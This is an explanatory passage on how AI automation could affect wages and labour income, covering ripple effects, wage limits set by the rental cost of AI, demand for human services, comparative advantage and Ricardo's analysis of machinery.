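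AI can lower people's pay even if it never affects their own tasks. Displaced workers look for other work they can do, and their competition lowers wages there. Acemoglu and colleagues call these *ripple effects*. If many former office workers apply for jobs in home care, carers' pay may stagnate even though demand for care is growing. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 per cent of the change in wage differences between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. Growth in firms' profit margins played a smaller part.

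### Wages if AI can do nearly all work

In every version of the compensation argument, spending eventually reaches a sector that needs workers. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the work there. If AI and robots could also do the work in the sectors where demand is growing, spending would still move to those sectors but would not create jobs there.

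In the bleakest view, wages then fall towards the cost of the machines. In Yango's model, as labour and AI become perfect substitutes, nobody pays a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work. Suppose one AI system does as much as ten people and costs $200 an hour to rent. A person can then earn at most $20 an hour. If companies build so many systems that the rent falls to $20, that limit falls to $2. Autor and Salomons describe a 2017 model by Daniel Susskind in which automation gradually spreads to every kind of task and workers end up impoverished.

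Total labour income can be sustained for a long time before that point if the economy grows fast enough. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* derives a condition for labour income to stay above zero as automation nears completion. Labour income is labour's share multiplied by output, so output must grow at least as fast as the share shrinks. If the share halved every ten years, the economy would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year, far faster than rich countries have grown in recent decades.

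Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks for people could keep labour's share of income stable indefinitely, provided they appear as fast as machines take over old ones. That is unlikely if AI can also do most of the new tasks.

A more promising source of work is demand for services that people want from a human. Suppose households spend half their money on these services and half on things that AI makes, and the AI-made things become 100 times cheaper relative to human time. By the formula from Ngai and Pissarides, if *ε* is 0.5, spending on human services rises to 91 per cent of the total, and most income goes to workers. If *ε* is 1.5, it falls to 9 per cent. The outcome depends on whether people regard an AI tutor or therapist as a good substitute for a human one. Even Baumol, who used musicians as an example of workers who could not become more productive, acknowledged that recordings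 and broadcasts were close substitutes for live performance.

Demand for human services also depends on who has the money. If most income went to the owners of AI, workers would rely on those owners to buy human services, much as Ricardo thought workers relied on landlords to hire servants. An owner with a thousand times an ordinary family's income is unlikely to employ a thousand times as many teachers.

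Comparative advantage, a principle economists also associate with Ricardo, is a different reason for optimism. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce either ten lessons or 1,000 units of engineering work, while a person can produce either one lesson or one unit of engineering. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 units of engineering for each lesson it teaches, while a person gives up only one. As long as AI systems are scarce, it makes sense to use them for engineering and let people teach.

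Comparative advantage is a sound reason to expect that people would still have useful work, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. The teacher's wage can't exceed a tenth of the rent of an AI system, so it falls as systems become plentiful and their rent drops. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of haulage after the engine arrived, but the work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

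Ricardo's chapter on machinery contains a similar case. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would get a larger harvest if he used the food for 50 of them to feed horses instead. He replaces the 50 men with horses, and they lose their living unless the extra income is enough to employ them too. AI systems and people may compete for electricity and land in the same way, which would raise the cost of living and lower wages.

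People who own some of the machines are much better off than people whose only income comes from work. In a group of models that Autor and Salomons mention, rapid labour-saving progress first benefits skilled workers and owners of capital, and later impoverishes people who cannot invest. In these models, low wages make saving hardest for the people who most need to do it.
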